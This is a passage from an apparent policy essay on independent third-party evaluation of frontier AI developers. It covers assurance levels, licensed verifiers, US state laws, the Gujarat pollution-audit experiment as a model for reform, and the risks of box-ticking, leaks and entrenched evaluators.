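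Finally, the company asks to delete the sentence that says its public claim was wrong, arguing that "almost all" referred to a different kind of work. The fourth rule doesn't allow that deletion, though the evaluator could print the company's explanation beside the sentence. Readers would lose the exact figure and some of the proof, but they would still learn that the company had overstated its monitoring.

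The delays could add up to 50 business days, or ten weeks, a long time when people are already using the model. The evaluator should therefore be able to show the board the full draft at once. The clause also favours publication in the rare cases where a conclusion itself reveals a secret, and some developers would respond by showing evaluators less.

### Levels of assurance and licensed verifiers

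Good contract terms do not guarantee that an evaluator's evidence will be strong enough to support its conclusions. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws this distinction in its title. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI's offices but couldn't question the model involved. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

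Readers therefore need to know how much confidence an assessment deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims, and examine risks across the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It says the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

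The levels would make it harder for a company to present a light review as a thorough audit. An auditor would also have to state the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. Companies that change their models every few weeks would find this awkward, but an old report on a changed system can easily mislead people.

Kalkar and colleagues discuss licensing independent verification organisations, bodies of experts that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A separate oversight body would decide which organisations qualified and check that they continued to qualify. Each finding would apply only to a particular version of the system, use and setting. The same model might need independent verification when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when someone uses it to draft emails.

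American states have begun to pass laws along these lines. In September 2026, California created an official status for such organisations, but didn't require developers to use them. Connecticut is piloting a scheme with up to five of them. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

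Under the Illinois law, a developer can't avoid outside scrutiny by refusing every evaluator. But Charnock and colleagues quote the law as requiring the developer to "retain a third party" to check its compliance, so the company apparently still hires its own auditor. An experiment in India shows what can go wrong when companies do this.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat required many of its factories to have their pollution audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

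They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one, factories went on hiring auditors as before. In the other, the researchers changed the system in several ways over two years:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a separate technical team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how accurate their measurements were.

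Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the old incentives were more to blame than dishonest individuals.

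Emissions from factories in the reformed group also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants. The drop was fairly modest, but it came mostly from the worst polluters. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A government that copied only the central fund might get much less benefit.

### What would carry over to AI

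| Part of the Gujarat reform | Possible version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lottery among qualified evaluators with no close ties to the developer | Very few evaluators qualify for some risks |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | A charge on developers, which an independent body pays out | Someone must set the charge and keep the companies from controlling the fund |
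| Repeat measurements | A second team repeats some tests on the same checkpoint with the same access | Honest evaluators can get different results |
| Pay for accuracy | A bonus when the second team confirms the results | Evaluators might avoid unusual findings |
| Reports to a regulator | Full reports to a public body that can act on them | Few governments have such a body |

Assigning evaluators by lottery would most directly address their fear of losing access. If four evaluators are equally likely to get the next assignment, each has a 25% chance, however critical its last report was. The lottery would matter most to METR, while a central fund would do more for paid evaluators such as Apollo.

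Choosing an evaluator by lottery for every assessment would waste what evaluators had learned about a company. With four evaluators in the pool, each would assess the same company only about once in four assessments. Choosing one by lottery for a term of two or three years would be a reasonable compromise. A lottery would only work where several organisations could do the job. If only one team could test for a certain biological risk, that team would get the work every time.

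The shortage of evaluators is probably the biggest obstacle. Apollo planned to send six people to OpenAI. If six developers each hosted a team of that size all year, they would need 36 people, more than METR's entire technical staff of 27. Repeat tests and rotation would require even more people. It would be sensible to start by drawing lots for one or two well-understood tests and using the fund to train people for the rest.

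Rechecking an AI evaluation would also be harder than rechecking an audit in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney. Two honest teams could publish very different numbers for the same model, as METR's time-horizon test of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. A second team could more reliably check whether the records supported the first team's report, or whether a developer's redactions affected its conclusions.

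Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. This would stop each company from paying its own evaluator, but it could leave the industry as a whole in control, because the leading AI companies created the forum. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate who pays from who evaluates, ideally without burdening taxpayers.

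The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes putting accreditation, funding and safeguards for independence under one organisation. It says that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or evaluators they select. That overlooks uninvited testers, but it is true of most work on unreleased models. A clearinghouse could also run the lottery, but it would then have great power over evaluators. They might become as anxious to please it as they now are to please developers, so it would need published rules and a way to appeal.

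### Box-ticking, leaks and large firms

Mandatory audits can become a formality. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Brundage and colleagues, who also worry about box-ticking, want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms.

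Gujarat's experience partly supports the critics, because the law there already required audits and many of the reports were false. But auditors reported much more truthfully once factories no longer chose and paid them. The objection is therefore stronger against a law that lets developers hire their own auditors, as Illinois's seems to, than against mandatory audits in general.

Wider access also creates more chances for leaks, since an embedded evaluator might overhear a conversation about an unrelated secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest physical safeguards and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They argue that an evaluator under strong enough restrictions might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

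Developers also have reason to worry that a court may order them or an evaluator to hand over what the evaluator wrote. In 2020 an American court made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A contract can require the evaluator to warn the developer of such an order and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Beyond that, the paper says, developers will largely have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never expose wrongdoing would provide little assurance. While assessments are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take this risk, which is one of the better arguments for making assessments mandatory.

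Audits could also help large companies by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $500 million a year, but only 0.01% for one that brings in $50 billion. Lawmakers can exempt small developers from audits, as Illinois does. A central fund could also charge in proportion to revenue. At a rate of 0.02%, the smaller company would pay $100,000 and the larger one $10 million, enough between them for both audits. The larger company would object, but larger companies also tend to have more users and more powerful models.

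The same rules could entrench today's evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that some people were connected with several members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and linked many of the organisations to money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long interested in AI risk. If this small network both wrote the standards and decided who met them, newcomers with different priorities might struggle to get in. Kalkar and colleagues' separate oversight body would help if its members came from outside the network. The central fund could also pay new organisations to recheck established evaluators' work, so that the newcomers gained experience before taking on a whole assessment.
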